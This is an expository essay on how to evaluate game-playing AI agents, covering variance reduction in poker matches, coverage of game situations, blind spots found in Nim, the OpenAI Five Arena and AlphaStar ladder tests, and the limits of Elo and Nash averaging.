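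In the test between two programs, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by about 69%. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it fell by a factor of about ten. A match that needed 270,000 hands would need about 26,000 with AIVAT.

AIVAT helped even more with DeepStack. Moravčík and colleagues had DeepStack play 44,852 hands against 33 professionals, and it won by 492 mbb, slightly more than four standard errors above zero. With AIVAT the estimate was 486 mbb, more than 20 standard errors above zero. The correction reduced the standard deviation by 85%, so the same precision required about 44 times fewer hands. This made 3,000 hands enough to assess results against individual players. DeepStack beat ten of the 11 professionals who completed that many by a statistically significant margin, but its 70 mbb lead over the eleventh could have been luck.

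AIVAT can't correct for who stops playing. DeepStack won an average of 394 mbb against the 11 players who finished, which implies that it won roughly 740 mbb from the other 22, about what a player loses by folding every hand. Only the top three finishers received prizes, so players who fell behind had little reason to continue or to concentrate. The 394 figure is probably the better guide to how DeepStack does against professionals who are trying.

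The correction also gives researchers another way to fool themselves. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, took 10,000 published hands from an experiment with the poker program Pluribus and deliberately fitted the estimates to the results. With one set of estimates, Pluribus and all 13 humans appeared to win by more than 2,000 mbb, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. With others, they could make the same player a significant winner or loser. They stress that the original Pluribus analysis was correct. But Pluribus had lost chips overall, and the claim that it was superhuman rested on AIVAT. When a claim depends on the correction in this way, readers need to know that the researchers set the estimates before they saw the hands.

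### What a longer match cannot settle

All these calculations apply only to the opponents and situations sampled in the games. DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from DeepMind, won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon in 2022, which gives a lower bound of 73%. At the world championship the following year, it won 19 games and lost nine, or 68%, and lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met. Sokota and colleagues point out that strong players had largely left Gravon by the time of the 2022 test. Its opponents there also did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for an exploit. The 73% bound could have been correct for the Gravon opponents but too high for those at the championship.

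OpenAI Five's 7,257 competitive public games measured its average win rate very precisely, but that average did not indicate its chances against the team that beat it ten times in a row. More games from the same source would not have fixed this. Likewise, a longer match can measure how often a rare blind spot comes up by chance, but not how often an opponent who knows about it could force it.

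## How much of the space of situations to cover

A longer match mostly repeats the situations its players tend to create, so an organiser must also choose other situations to test. Coverage is the share of situations, or kinds of situation, that training or testing has reached. This figure means little until someone has decided what counts as one situation and how much each one matters.

### Why a percentage of all states is no use

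Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. Moravčík and colleagues compare it with two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. A decision point is one combination of a player's own cards, the cards on the table and the bets so far. Canaan and Togelius quote an estimate of 10¹⁶⁸⁵ states for StarCraft, and the textbook *Learning to Play* gives the same figure.

No organiser can aim to test even a millionth of 1% of all Go positions. If a billion computers had each checked a billion positions every second since the Big Bang, they would have finished about 4 × 10³⁵ of them. As a percentage of all positions, that has more than 130 zeros after the decimal point.

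The percentage also depends on how you count the situations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning using Capsules in Advanced Game Environments* (2018) gives the calculation behind the StarCraft figure. It assumes that each of 400 units can be anywhere on a map of 128 × 128 squares, which gives (128 × 128)⁴⁰⁰ arrangements, and it ignores details such as the units' health and the players' resources. With 50 units, the same formula gives about 10²¹¹.

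Even with an exact count of decision points, the percentage a test covers can depend on details that may matter little to play. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, compared two versions of no-limit hold'em that both gave each player 200 big blinds. With a $2 big blind, the game has about 10⁴⁸ decision points. With a $100 big blind, it has about 6 × 10¹⁶¹, because each player has $20,000 and may bet any whole number of dollars. Johanson doubts that a player gains much from telling a $99 bet from a $101 bet when the stack is that large. Yet a test of the same number of decision points would cover a percentage of the larger game that is smaller by a factor of more than 10¹¹³.

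A plain percentage also weights all states equally. Most legal Go positions look like a random scatter of stones, and two people trying to win would never reach them. Testing an agent on these positions would reveal little about how it plays.

### Four measures of coverage

| Measure | Strength | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Situations weighted by how often normal play reaches them | Predicts results against similar opponents | Almost ignores whatever those opponents avoid |
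| Named classes, such as openings, maps and line-ups | Easy to plan, publish and check | Misses anything that nobody thought to list |
| Situations an opponent can force | Includes every exploit | Usually far too many to list |
| Complete solution | Leaves the opponent no way to gain from a mistake | Feasible only for fairly small games |

A tester who wants to weight situations by how often they occur in normal play can draw positions at random from ordinary games and check how often the agent picks a good move. The result depends on which games the positions come from. In OpenAI Five's public event, people abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games that the AI won, some of them straight after an unfavourable choice of heroes. Berner and colleagues counted these as wins, which is reasonable, but a game that stops early can't test late play. Without the abandoned games, the win rate is 99.0% over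 4,117 games, instead of 99.4% over 7,257.

Dividing situations into named classes makes gaps easier to see. StarCraft's three races allow nine pairings, counting which side plays which race, and AlphaStar's matches in December 2018 covered only one. But a list of classes contains only what its author thought of. OpenAI's list of item purchases did not include an early wand, and few people would have thought to list creep pulling.

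A class can also be too broad. Many older poker programs sorted the 10¹⁶⁰ decision points of no-limit hold'em into about 10¹⁴ groups and played the same way throughout each group. Slumbot and Act1, the two programs that lost heavily to well-chosen replies, both worked this way. A tester who tried one typical bet from each group could easily have missed how weak these programs were.

The situations that an opponent can force depend on how the agent plays. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against anybody, and an expert if it finds the best move in every position that can legally arise. They compare the champion to a fighter who is superb on open savanna and hopeless in the jungle, but who can always make the fight take place on the savanna. A test of whether anyone can beat such a player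 doesn't need to include positions that the player can always avoid.

If a Go program always makes the same move in the same position, only its opponent's choices create new lines of play. This reduces the number of games to test, but not nearly enough. Canaan and Togelius give rough figures of 300 possible moves per turn and 200 turns per game. With those figures, the number of possible games falls from 300²⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁹⁵, to 300¹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴⁸. Testers can't play them all, so they can only search for the dangerous ones, by hand or by training a program to find them.

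### Dota 2's line-ups

The version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions could play 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes. Each side needs five different heroes, and no hero can appear on both sides. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, the number of match-ups in the pool is

C(17, 5) × C(12, 5) = 6,188 × 792 = 4,900,896.

Irpan gives twice this number, which would be right if swapping the teams' corners of the map counted as a new match-up. OpenAI's figure of 11 million for its earlier pool of 18 heroes fits the formula without doubling.

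The full set of heroes allows C(117, 5) × C(112, 5), or about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ match-ups. The pool therefore contained 15% of the heroes but allowed only about two in ten billion of the match-ups. A developer who quotes only the 15% is giving a correct figure but making the coverage sound much better.

The 7,257 public games covered at most 0.15% of the pool's 4.9 million possible match-ups. In training, OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years, or roughly 500 million games of 45 minutes. That is about 100 games per match-up, though this is only a rough average because the pool changed during training. The same amount of training spread over all 117 heroes would have reached at most about two match-ups in every hundred million.

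An agent doesn't have to see every match-up if it learns how heroes work in general. Berner and colleagues found that early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, and they suggested that an agent could master the larger set with about that much extra training. However, their test games used only five heroes, so the experiment shows that adding heroes did little harm to play with those five, but not how well the agent played the other 75.

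OpenAI also spent several weeks in the main project training with up to 25 heroes. The system's play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players and was still improving, but not fast enough to reach professional level before the match. OpenAI was unsure whether the system needed a larger network, more training time with the new heroes or better ways of matching opponents. Good results with 17 heroes are therefore weak evidence of how well the system would play the other 100.

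Coverage can also go out of date. OpenAI dropped the hero Lich from the pool after a game update changed his abilities, and it moved to another new version of Dota eight days before the match against the world champions. An organiser should publish the game version along with the list of heroes.

Software testers often settle for trying every pair of settings together at least once when there are too many combinations to test. The same idea works for line-ups. Seventeen heroes form 136 pairs, and a team of five contains ten of them, so the agent would need at least 14 games to play every pair on its own team. A few dozen well-chosen games could also pit every hero against every other. With 117 heroes, covering the pairs on the agent's team alone would take at least 679 games. This method finds problems that two heroes cause together but may miss problems that require three.

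### The line-up that the audience chose

Someone who wants the agent to lose can also choose its line-up. At the Benchmark event in August 2018, the audience gave OpenAI Five a line-up that the system rated at a 2.9% chance of winning. OpenAI reported that the estimate rose to 17% at one point before the system lost.

The audience needed no access to the system, since OpenAI had published the 18 available heroes with the match rules. The audience produced a line-up this bad at the first attempt, but the organisers might never have seen one if they had drawn line-ups at random for a few games.

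OpenAI's system had already estimated its chance of winning each of the 11 million match-ups from an artificial opening moment, so that it could choose its own heroes. An organiser could ask for these estimates and test some of the match-ups with the lowest ones. Estimating every match-up for all 117 heroes would take about 700 years at a million match-ups per second. The estimates also come from what the agent learned in self-play, so they would probably miss a line-up whose strength depends on a trick that self-play never found.

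The loss may not reveal a blind spot, because some line-ups are so poor that any team would lose with them. The organisers could have checked this by having the two sides swap heroes and play again. If the humans had also lost with the audience's choice, the line-up would probably explain the loss. If they had won, OpenAI Five might have been worse than people at playing those heroes, although a single pair of games would be weak evidence.

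The third-party line-ups that OpenAI used at The International later that month were a fairer test of how well the agent does when neither side chooses. It makes sense to report games separately according to whether the agent, a neutral party or someone hostile to the agent chose its line-up, because they measure different things.

### How training seeks coverage

OpenAI's first Dota agent began to beat humans only after the team varied the units' properties in training, which forced it to deal with fights that its usual style would never have produced. OpenAI Five trained with the same kind of variation and also played against past versions of itself.

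OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against earlier versions. An agent that faces only its latest copy only has to beat one style of play, and it can lose the ability to beat others. OpenAI called this strategy collapse.

Berner and colleagues describe how the system picked the earlier versions. Each past version *i* had a score *q*ᵢ, and its chance of selection, *p*ᵢ, was proportional to e raised to the power *q*ᵢ. If the current agent lost to that version, the score stayed the same. If the current agent won, the score fell by

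0.01 / (*N* × *p*ᵢ),

where *N* is the number of past versions. Old versions that always lost therefore faded out, while those that could still win kept coming back. Dividing by *p*ᵢ meant that a version didn't fall behind just because the system had picked it often. This method gives the agent practice against strategies that it used to play, but not against ones that no version ever tried.

OpenAI also randomised the heroes and their items. A script normally bought a fixed set of items for each hero, but during training OpenAI added, removed or swapped some of them. Berner and colleagues point out that a team with random items tends to be weaker. The agent may therefore have met unusual items mostly when playing weak opponents, which is less useful than facing a strong player who chose them for a reason.

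Randomisation also helped with Roshan, a powerful monster that players can fight for a reward. Early agents were too weak to beat it and learned to stay away, so they would not have discovered when they had become strong enough. The team randomly set its health between zero and the normal amount, which let the agents win sometimes and learn that the fight could be worthwhile. Another change made each hero stay in certain parts of the map, but a later experiment found little benefit.

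Training with more variety can make an agent worse. When OpenAI trained a second agent with the full set of items from the beginning, an item called Divine Rapier set off a feedback loop that lowered the agent's skill against a fixed set of opponents. When the team banned the item, the agent's skill kept improving. The first agent encountered the item later in training and did not have this problem.

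Moravčík and colleagues trained the main networks of DeepStack, a poker program, on 11 million randomly generated situations, with random cards, pot sizes and probabilities for the hands each player might hold. The networks therefore learned about many situations that two good players would rarely create. Random generation is easier in poker than in Dota, where a random arrangement of heroes, items and buildings may make no sense.

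All of these methods expose an agent to additional situations that its developers chose or that earlier versions happened to explore. Varying health and speed, for example, did not prepare the 2017 bot for creep pulling.

### Random games and deliberate steering

If an agent has a blind spot that comes up in one of every 1,000 ordinary games, the chance of missing it in *n* random games is 0.999ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% at about 3,000 games, as the rule of three predicts. A 20-game match has a 2% chance of including the blind spot. At 45 minutes each, 3,000 games of Dota played nonstop would take about three months.

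Someone also has to recognise the blind spot when it appears. If the agent loses one game in twenty for other reasons, 3,000 games will contain about three losses from the blind spot and 150 from other causes. The final score will look normal, and the three blind-spot losses will be easy to miss unless someone studies the lost games.

An opponent who knows about the blind spot doesn't have to wait for it. How often a situation arises depends on both players and on luck:

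frequency = chance of the opponent's choices × chance of the agent's choices × chance of any random events.

Each chance here is conditional on the game so far. Suppose the blind spot appears only after the opponent makes ten particular choices, and an ordinary player would make each of them half the time. The opponent's part of the product is then (½)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. A player who knows the sequence makes all ten choices on purpose, which raises that part to 1. If the agent always responds the same way and luck plays no role, that player reaches the blind spot in every game.

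Making the sequence longer hardly protects the agent. With twenty such choices, the situation would arise in about one ordinary game in a million, and finding it at random would take about three million games. But the informed player would only have to remember ten more choices.

The formula also shows that a rare flaw stays rare when the opponent can't create the situation that exposes it. A poker player can't arrange to be dealt a pair of aces, which come once in 221 hands, so a flaw that appears only against aces is hard to exploit. A flaw in the response to an unusual bet is much more dangerous, because the opponent decides how much to bet. An agent can also make a blind spot harder to reach by varying its own play.

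Testers can use the formula too, by starting games from unusual positions. If a game begins with five of the ten choices already made, the remaining five happen by chance in one of every 32 games, and 95 random games are enough for a 95% chance of seeing the blind spot. Testers won't know in advance which starting position leads towards it, so they have to try a variety.

A developer would be right that such rare flaws don't matter if the claim is only that the agent usually beats professionals who have never studied it. Human champions have odd weaknesses too, and removing a flaw that loses the agent one game in 1,000 would raise its average score by at most 0.1 percentage points. Fixing common mistakes would do more for most players.

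It fails when people can play the agent repeatedly and share what they learn. If one opponent in 1,000 knows the exploit, that person will trigger the blind spot about as often as all the others together do by accident. Losses can also be concentrated among a few opponents. At its public event, OpenAI Five lost 42 games to 29 of the 3,193 teams, and one team won ten in a row, almost a quarter of those losses. A random sample of opponents would almost certainly have missed that team.

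The objection is stronger when it is about how hard a flaw is to find. If no person or program ever finds the flaw, the agent will only occasionally lose because of it, by accident. But if one search succeeds and the winner publishes the method, others can use it. The developer would have to argue that nobody is likely to find the flaw, and its rarity in ordinary games is weak evidence for that.

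Organisers can divide the games between ordinary play, a published list of classes of situation, and attempts to find an exploit. They should report a separate score for each. An agent might win 95% of ordinary games but only 20% of games against people hunting for weaknesses. A combined win rate would then depend mainly on how many games of each kind the organisers scheduled.

### Counting blind spots in Nim

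In most games, it is hard to tell how many blind spots a test has missed because nobody knows the best move in every position. Nim is an exception because it has a known solution. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. In a study published in *Machine Learning* in 2026, Zhou and Riis trained agents on Nim and compared their moves with the known solution.

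The solution is to write the heap sizes in binary, one above the other, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even.

Suppose the heaps hold 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 counters, which in binary are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0101 and 1001. From left to right, the columns contain one, two, one and five 1s, so three of the counts are odd. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9, which leaves 2, or 0010, and changes the counts to zero, two, two and four, all even.

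Zhou and Riis built their agents in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. One neural network suggests moves, another estimates who is winning, and a search tries out possible continuations. The networks learn from games the agent plays against itself. They used three starting positions. The first had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the second added a heap of 11, and the third added another of 13.

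| Heaps | Possible positions | How often the network correctly judged who was winning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Slightly over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% |

These games are tiny compared with Go, and a laptop could check every position. Even so, the five-heap agent had serious blind spots. In the position above, its network gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight counters, a losing move. After more than four million simulated continuations, the agent still hadn't identified the winning move. Judging by the published percentages, it had tried that move only about nine times.

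The same agent played the normal starting position very well. It gave a 97.9% probability to the winning first move, taking the whole heap of nine. A match that always began there could have made the agent look much more reliable than it was. With seven heaps, the agent did badly from the start, failing to find any of the three winning first moves.

The 90% figure for five heaps is also less impressive than it looks, because a program that called every position a win would be right 90% of the time. For any sizes of the four smaller heaps, exactly one size of the largest makes all the column counts even, so the player to move loses in 384 of the 3,840 positions and can win in the rest. Testers should report accuracy separately for won and lost positions, because an average can hide a failure to tell them apart.

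Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to find out why the agents struggled. In one, they replaced the networks with tables that stored a separate entry for every five-heap position. The table for choosing moves became about 80% accurate, roughly twice as accurate as the network. So self-play had reached enough positions, and the main problem was how the network generalised from them.

The other experiment used the same five heaps, but each player could take counters only from certain ones. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the agent learned it within ten rounds of training. Both games use the same arrangements of counters, so the number of positions is a poor guide to how hard a game is to learn.

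Ordinary Nim is difficult for these networks because adding one counter to a heap can change who is winning. A network that ignores even a small part of the position may have no useful information about who is winning. But in chess or Go, seeing most of the board usually gives a fair idea of who is ahead. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) therefore says the study does not diminish what self-play has achieved in those games. We can't estimate the share of mistakes in Go from the share in Nim.

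Zhou and Riis also acknowledge that they did not try every kind of network or training setup. A follow-up, *NIM*, reports that a network could learn to play better when its input included the previous position as well as the current one, because it could then learn to undo the effect of the opponent's last move. Some of the original failures therefore came from how the researchers presented the game to the network.

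Related blind spots turn up in chess. Zhou and Riis examined a position from a game between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, a very strong program in the AlphaZero style. Leela could have forced checkmate in five moves but did not find it after examining more than a million positions. A conventional chess program would normally find such a checkmate almost at once. Testers can collect positions like this, where they can prove the right answer, and test programs on them without a human champion.

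Nim also shows how an agent can be unbeatable without understanding the game. Zhou and Riis imagine one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. That leaves 100 single counters, and the players take turns until the first player takes the last. An agent that has learned only this opening move will win every time it starts, although the game has about 4 × 10³⁰ positions. If the organiser removes one of the single counters before play begins, the same opening move loses. The winning move is now to take just one counter from the heap of two, which the agent has not learned.

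### Complete coverage in checkers

Checkers is the best-known large game that researchers have come close to covering completely. *Checker is solved* (2007) reports that the game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions and that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. According to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta kept dozens of computers working on the proof for 18 years.

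The proof covers the game from its normal starting position. A program that follows it will not lose, whatever its opponent does, but it does not need the best move for positions it would never allow. In Zhou and Riis's terms, it is a champion but may not be an expert. If a draw is worth half a point, its worst-case score is ½ and its exploitability is 0. No exhibition match could strengthen the claim that nobody can beat it. But like the random player in rock-paper-scissors, it might win fewer games against weak opponents than a program that sets traps for them.

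In poker, complete coverage quickly becomes impossible as the game gets larger. Two-player limit hold'em, where players can't choose the size of their bets, has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. Johanson calculated in 2013 that solving it with a standard method would take 523 terabytes of memory. That was impractical at the time, but researchers could already compute the best response to any given limit program and so measure its worst case exactly. Solving the larger no-limit game with the same standard method would take about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes).

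Johanson suggested studying a much smaller no-limit game, with 20 cards, two rounds of betting and $20 stacks. It needs about 7 gigabytes, so an ordinary computer can solve it. A developer could train an agent on this game with the same method used for the full one, then check every decision. A serious failure would be a warning about the method, but a good result would be weaker evidence about the full game, because adding two heaps to Nim reduced a network's accuracy at judging who was winning from 90% to about 50%.

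## Testing against many different opponents

Each opponent steers a game towards situations they like, so more opponents can produce situations that no organiser thought to list. How much this helps depends on who the opponents are, what they know about the agent and how many games each plays.

### OG's two games and N0tail's prediction

OpenAI Five beat OG 2–0 in a best-of-three series on April 13, 2019. OG were the reigning world champions, but Irpan noted that one ranking of professional teams put them 11th by then. He didn't think this mattered much, because agents that could beat semi-professionals had usually needed only more training to beat professionals.

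After the match, N0tail predicted that OG would win at least one of five games and would win reliably over fifty. If their chance had been the same in every game, a 95% chance of at least one win in five would mean winning about 45% of games. A team that close to even would still lose the first two games 30% of the time. But N0tail was mainly predicting that his team would learn. According to Irpan, N0tail thought the agent had exploitable flaws in how it handled vision, meaning what each team can see of the map.

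Nobody ran the fifty-game series. OpenAI used the event to announce a different test, in which the public would play the agent.

### Four days in the Arena

OpenAI called the test OpenAI Five Arena and kept it open from the evening of April 18 to the end of April 21. It wanted to find out how far people could exploit the agent or otherwise beat it reliably. Berner and colleagues add that they wanted to see whether creative play, or play unlike anything in training, would work consistently. People could also play on the agent's team, but only the competitive games count here.

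| OpenAI Five Arena | |
|---|---|
| Human teams | 3,193 |
| Competitive games | 7,257 |
| Wins for OpenAI Five | 7,215, of which people abandoned 3,140 |
| Losses | 42, to 29 teams |
| Longest run of human wins | 10, by one team |

The agent's win rate was 99.4% with abandoned games counted as wins and 99.0% with them excluded, and the true figure is probably in between. A few people left for technical or personal reasons, so counting every abandoned game as a win slightly overstates the win rate. But most people who quit were probably losing, so excluding those games removes many that the agent would have won.

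News reports mixed these figures up. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives 4,075 wins, which excludes abandoned games, with a 99.4% win rate, which goes with the full count of 7,215 wins. The headline also treats the share of games the bot won as the share of players it defeated, though the share of teams that never beat it was 99.1%.

The first human win came after 459 games and just over six hours. ONE Esports credits it to Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, which won in 45 minutes. At the event's average rate of one loss in 173 games, the agent would have only about a 7% chance of winning 459 games in a row. The challengers may have improved over the four days, or the early ones may have been weaker.

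ONE Esports also describes how one team won ten games in a row. Its players avoided group fights, which OpenAI Five relied on heavily, and attacked along separate routes, a tactic called split-pushing. They killed the agent's creeps before the creeps reached the human base. Dota's buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the agent's heroes struggled to break into the base.

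The humans used invisibility to escape ambushes and to attack buildings before slipping away, and they bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once they had exposed the agent's Ancient, the building whose destruction ends the game, they could destroy it quickly because the agent was slow to defend it. Creep pulling had beaten the 2017 bot in a similar way, by keeping the bot's creeps away from where they were needed.

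### Losses spread evenly and losses to a few teams

Suppose an agent plays 100 games against each of 100 teams and loses 100 of the 10,000 games. Its win rate is 99% whether every team beat it once or a single team beat it 100 times. In the first case, a team that has just won has only about a 1% chance of winning its next game. In the second, the winning team will probably win its next game too, and it may be able to teach the other teams how.

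The Arena's losses were somewhere between these extremes. Of the 42 losses, ten were to one team and 32 were to 28 other teams, so at least 24 of those 28 teams won exactly once. If the losses had been spread at random among teams that played equally often, there would have been about a three-in-four chance that no team won twice.

GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. This rate is inflated because choosing teams that won guarantees each of them a win. If the figure covers all their games together, the 29 teams played about 175, and one win each would give them a 17% win rate. They won 13 of the other 146 games, or 9%, and the team with the long streak had nine of those 13 wins. The remaining teams won about 3% of their other games, several times the overall rate of 0.6%, but this could be because they were better players.

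The people who beat the agent were strong players. GamesBeat counts 115 of them, most in Dota's top rank. Twenty-nine full teams have 145 places, so some people probably won with more than one team. The losses would then be even more concentrated than the number of teams suggests. Inconsistent counting of teams might also explain a puzzle in Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), which says that three other teams won three games in a row. With 29 separate winning teams, that would require at least 44 losses. Organisers can avoid this confusion by recording who played in each game as well as the team's name.

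### Did anyone find an easy exploit?

Brockman told GamesBeat that the Dota community had worked together to catalogue every weakness, but that "no one was able to find the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits" that hand-programmed bots suffer from. There is good evidence for this, since players shared ideas on Reddit and Discord throughout the event, yet at most a few teams won more than once. Two years earlier, by contrast, visitors playing the one-against-one bot won all fifty prizes in a single night.

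But OpenAI had also asked whether people could beat the agent reliably, and one team did. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) refers to "exploits that human players found" in OpenAI Five. Brockman called the agent's scripted parts, such as its item buying, a clear weakness that more training would not change, but he thought the agent could still learn to deal with invisibility.

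The event also lasted only four days. The average team played only 2.3 games, and nobody could practise against a private copy of the agent. We don't know how many teams had heard of the winning tactic before the Arena closed, or how many tried it and failed. Brockman was probably right that there was no trick an ordinary team could easily learn in that time, but with a month, more teams might have learned to win.

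OpenAI could have tested whether the exploit was easy to copy by asking the winning team to write down its method and giving the instructions to some teams that had lost. If those teams had kept losing, that would have meant the exploit took unusual skill or more practice.

N0tail's prediction was about one excellent team playing fifty games, so the Arena didn't test it by giving thousands of teams a few games each. One person spent nearly 30 hours with the agent, enough for about 40 games, but the average was two and a half hours, including games played on the agent's side. An organiser who wants to test an agent against both a wide range of players and experts with long practice should let many people play briefly and pay a few of the best to keep going.

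### AlphaStar's anonymous games

Everyone in the Arena knew they were playing OpenAI Five. When DeepMind tested AlphaStar on StarCraft II's public ladder later in 2019, it hid which player was the AI. According to Blizzard Entertainment's *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, European players could opt in to possibly facing AlphaStar through the usual matchmaking system. Wins and losses changed their ratings as normal, and AlphaStar did not learn from the games.

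Vinyals and colleagues tested versions from three stages of training, with a separate agent for each of StarCraft's three races.

| Version | Training | Games per race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Human games only | 30 | Average rating of 3,699, above 84% of players |
| Mid | 27 days in the league | 60 | Top 0.5% |
| Final | 44 days in the league | 30, starting from Mid's rating | 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, above 99.8% of players |

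The final version of AlphaStar won 61 of its 90 games, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. This 68% win rate is hard to interpret alone because matchmaking pairs players of similar strength, so a player at any skill level will win about half the time once their rating has settled. AlphaStar's rating is more informative. It was in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players in the region, which means up to 135 players could have been at that level or above. The results for particular pairings of races are much less certain, because 30 games split among three opposing races give only about ten games per pairing.

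AlphaStar played anonymously, which helped keep its opponents' behaviour normal. Blizzard explained that DeepMind wanted people to use their usual mix of strategies. Someone who knows they are playing a famous AI may get nervous, or try something strange that they would never risk against a person. Without those effects, the ladder gives a good estimate of AlphaStar's average performance against the players who opted in. Those players may have been more curious about AI than most, and they knew that any opponent might be AlphaStar.

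Anonymity also kept opponents from learning about the agent. Players who noticed a bad habit couldn't tell that the same opponent had shown it against somebody else, so they couldn't pool what they had seen. They also couldn't request a rematch to retry an idea. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before. The ladder games could not measure how much a well-informed opponent would gain from that vulnerability.

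DeepMind found it harder than expected to hide which accounts belonged to its AI. After 50 games, players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. In the replays, they also saw actions that would be extremely difficult for a person. DeepMind then began switching accounts regularly. Anyone planning a similar test should use irregular schedules from the start and record when players first become suspicious.

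An organiser could combine the two approaches by testing one frozen agent in two stages. The agent would first play anonymously. Then the organiser would reveal its accounts, publish the replays and let people request rematches. If the agent scored much worse in the second stage against players of similar strength, those players must have gained a large advantage from knowing about it. DeepMind released all its replays, but it did not follow the anonymous games with a public stage.

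### Elo ratings and circular results

Once an agent has faced many opponents, people often summarise its results in an Elo rating. The formula behind it, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives the chance that A beats B from their ratings *R*:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. After each game, the system adds *K* × (actual score − predicted score) to a player's rating, where *K* is often 16 or 32. With *K* = 32, a player with a 90% chance of winning gains about 3 points for a win and drops about 29 for a loss.

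Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. Each win rate means odds of 9 to 1, or an Elo gap of about 382 points. Adding the two gaps multiplies the odds, so A should beat C at odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8% of the time.

But that prediction relies on skill being the only thing that matters. C may happen to have a style that gives A trouble. Results are non-transitive when A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Suppose C wins 60% of its games against A, and every pair plays equally often. The Elo ratings that fit these results best give the following predictions:

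| Pairing | True win rate of the first player | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 90% | 60% |
| B against C | 90% | 60% |
| A against C | 40% | 70% |

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) prove that Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted total of wins matches the actual total. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves would get the same rating, so Elo would predict an even match between any two of them, such as paper and rock. The predicted totals would match the actual ones, but all three individual predictions would be wrong.

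Balduzzi and colleagues also found a circle among real Go programs. They rated seven versions of AlphaGo and another program, Zen, and looked closely at three of them. One was an AlphaGo version that used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another was an AlphaGo version that used a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction |
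|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Value version against Zen | 40% | 58% |

Elo gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extended system that gives each program two extra numbers to describe its style predicted win rates of 72%, 98% and 46%, with the right favourite each time. A few extra numbers can therefore describe a known circle, but they could not have revealed Zen's advantage over the value version if nobody had included Zen in the tests.

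Two agents with nearly equal ratings can also differ in how well they cope with particular opponents. In a simplified version of AlphaStar's training, Vinyals and colleagues compared pure self-play with a mixture of self-play and games against the past versions that were hardest to beat. Pure self-play produced an agent rated 1,519 and the mixture produced one rated 1,540, which implies that the second would win about 53% of games between them. But each agent's win rate against the past version it did worst against, averaged over training, was 46% for pure self-play and 71% for the mixture.

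### How the choice of opponents changes a ranking

An organiser can change who comes first without changing any of the players. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three programs in a circle. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time, so every program has an average score of 50%. Then somebody enters an exact copy of C:

| Program | Average with one C | Average with two Cs |
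|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 34% |
| B | 50% | 66% |
| C | 50% | 50% |

B now looks like the best program because it has two opponents it beats easily. This can happen by accident when one developer enters several versions of a program, or when most of the humans in a match trained at the same club.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a method called Nash averaging to remove this effect. It works as follows:

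1. Record how often each program beats each of the others.
2. Imagine two people who each secretly pick a program from the list and then have their picks play each other. They may pick at random, with any probabilities they like.
3. Find a set of probabilities that no other choice can beat on average, which is called a Nash equilibrium. If there are several, use the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.
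4. Score each program by its average result against opponents drawn with those probabilities.

With one C in the example, each program gets a probability of one third. With two copies of C, A and B still get one third each and each copy of C gets one sixth. All the programs still tie, so nobody gains from the copy. A program that loses to everyone gets a probability of zero, so a developer can't improve a score by adding weak opponents.

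Balduzzi and colleagues applied a version of this method to published results for 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first place under Nash averaging, although simple averages had suggested that the best programs were better than people. The researchers concluded that the collection had too many games that suited the programs. The tie is less informative than it sounds, because every player given any weight in a Nash equilibrium automatically gets the same top score.

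Nash averaging has drawbacks. When one program beats all the others, it receives all the weight, so every other program's score depends only on its results against that one. Small changes in results can also shift the weights a lot. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, two programs share the weight equally on one side of a threshold, but one of them receives all of it on the other side. After a match of ordinary length, a few lucky games could decide which side a program is on.

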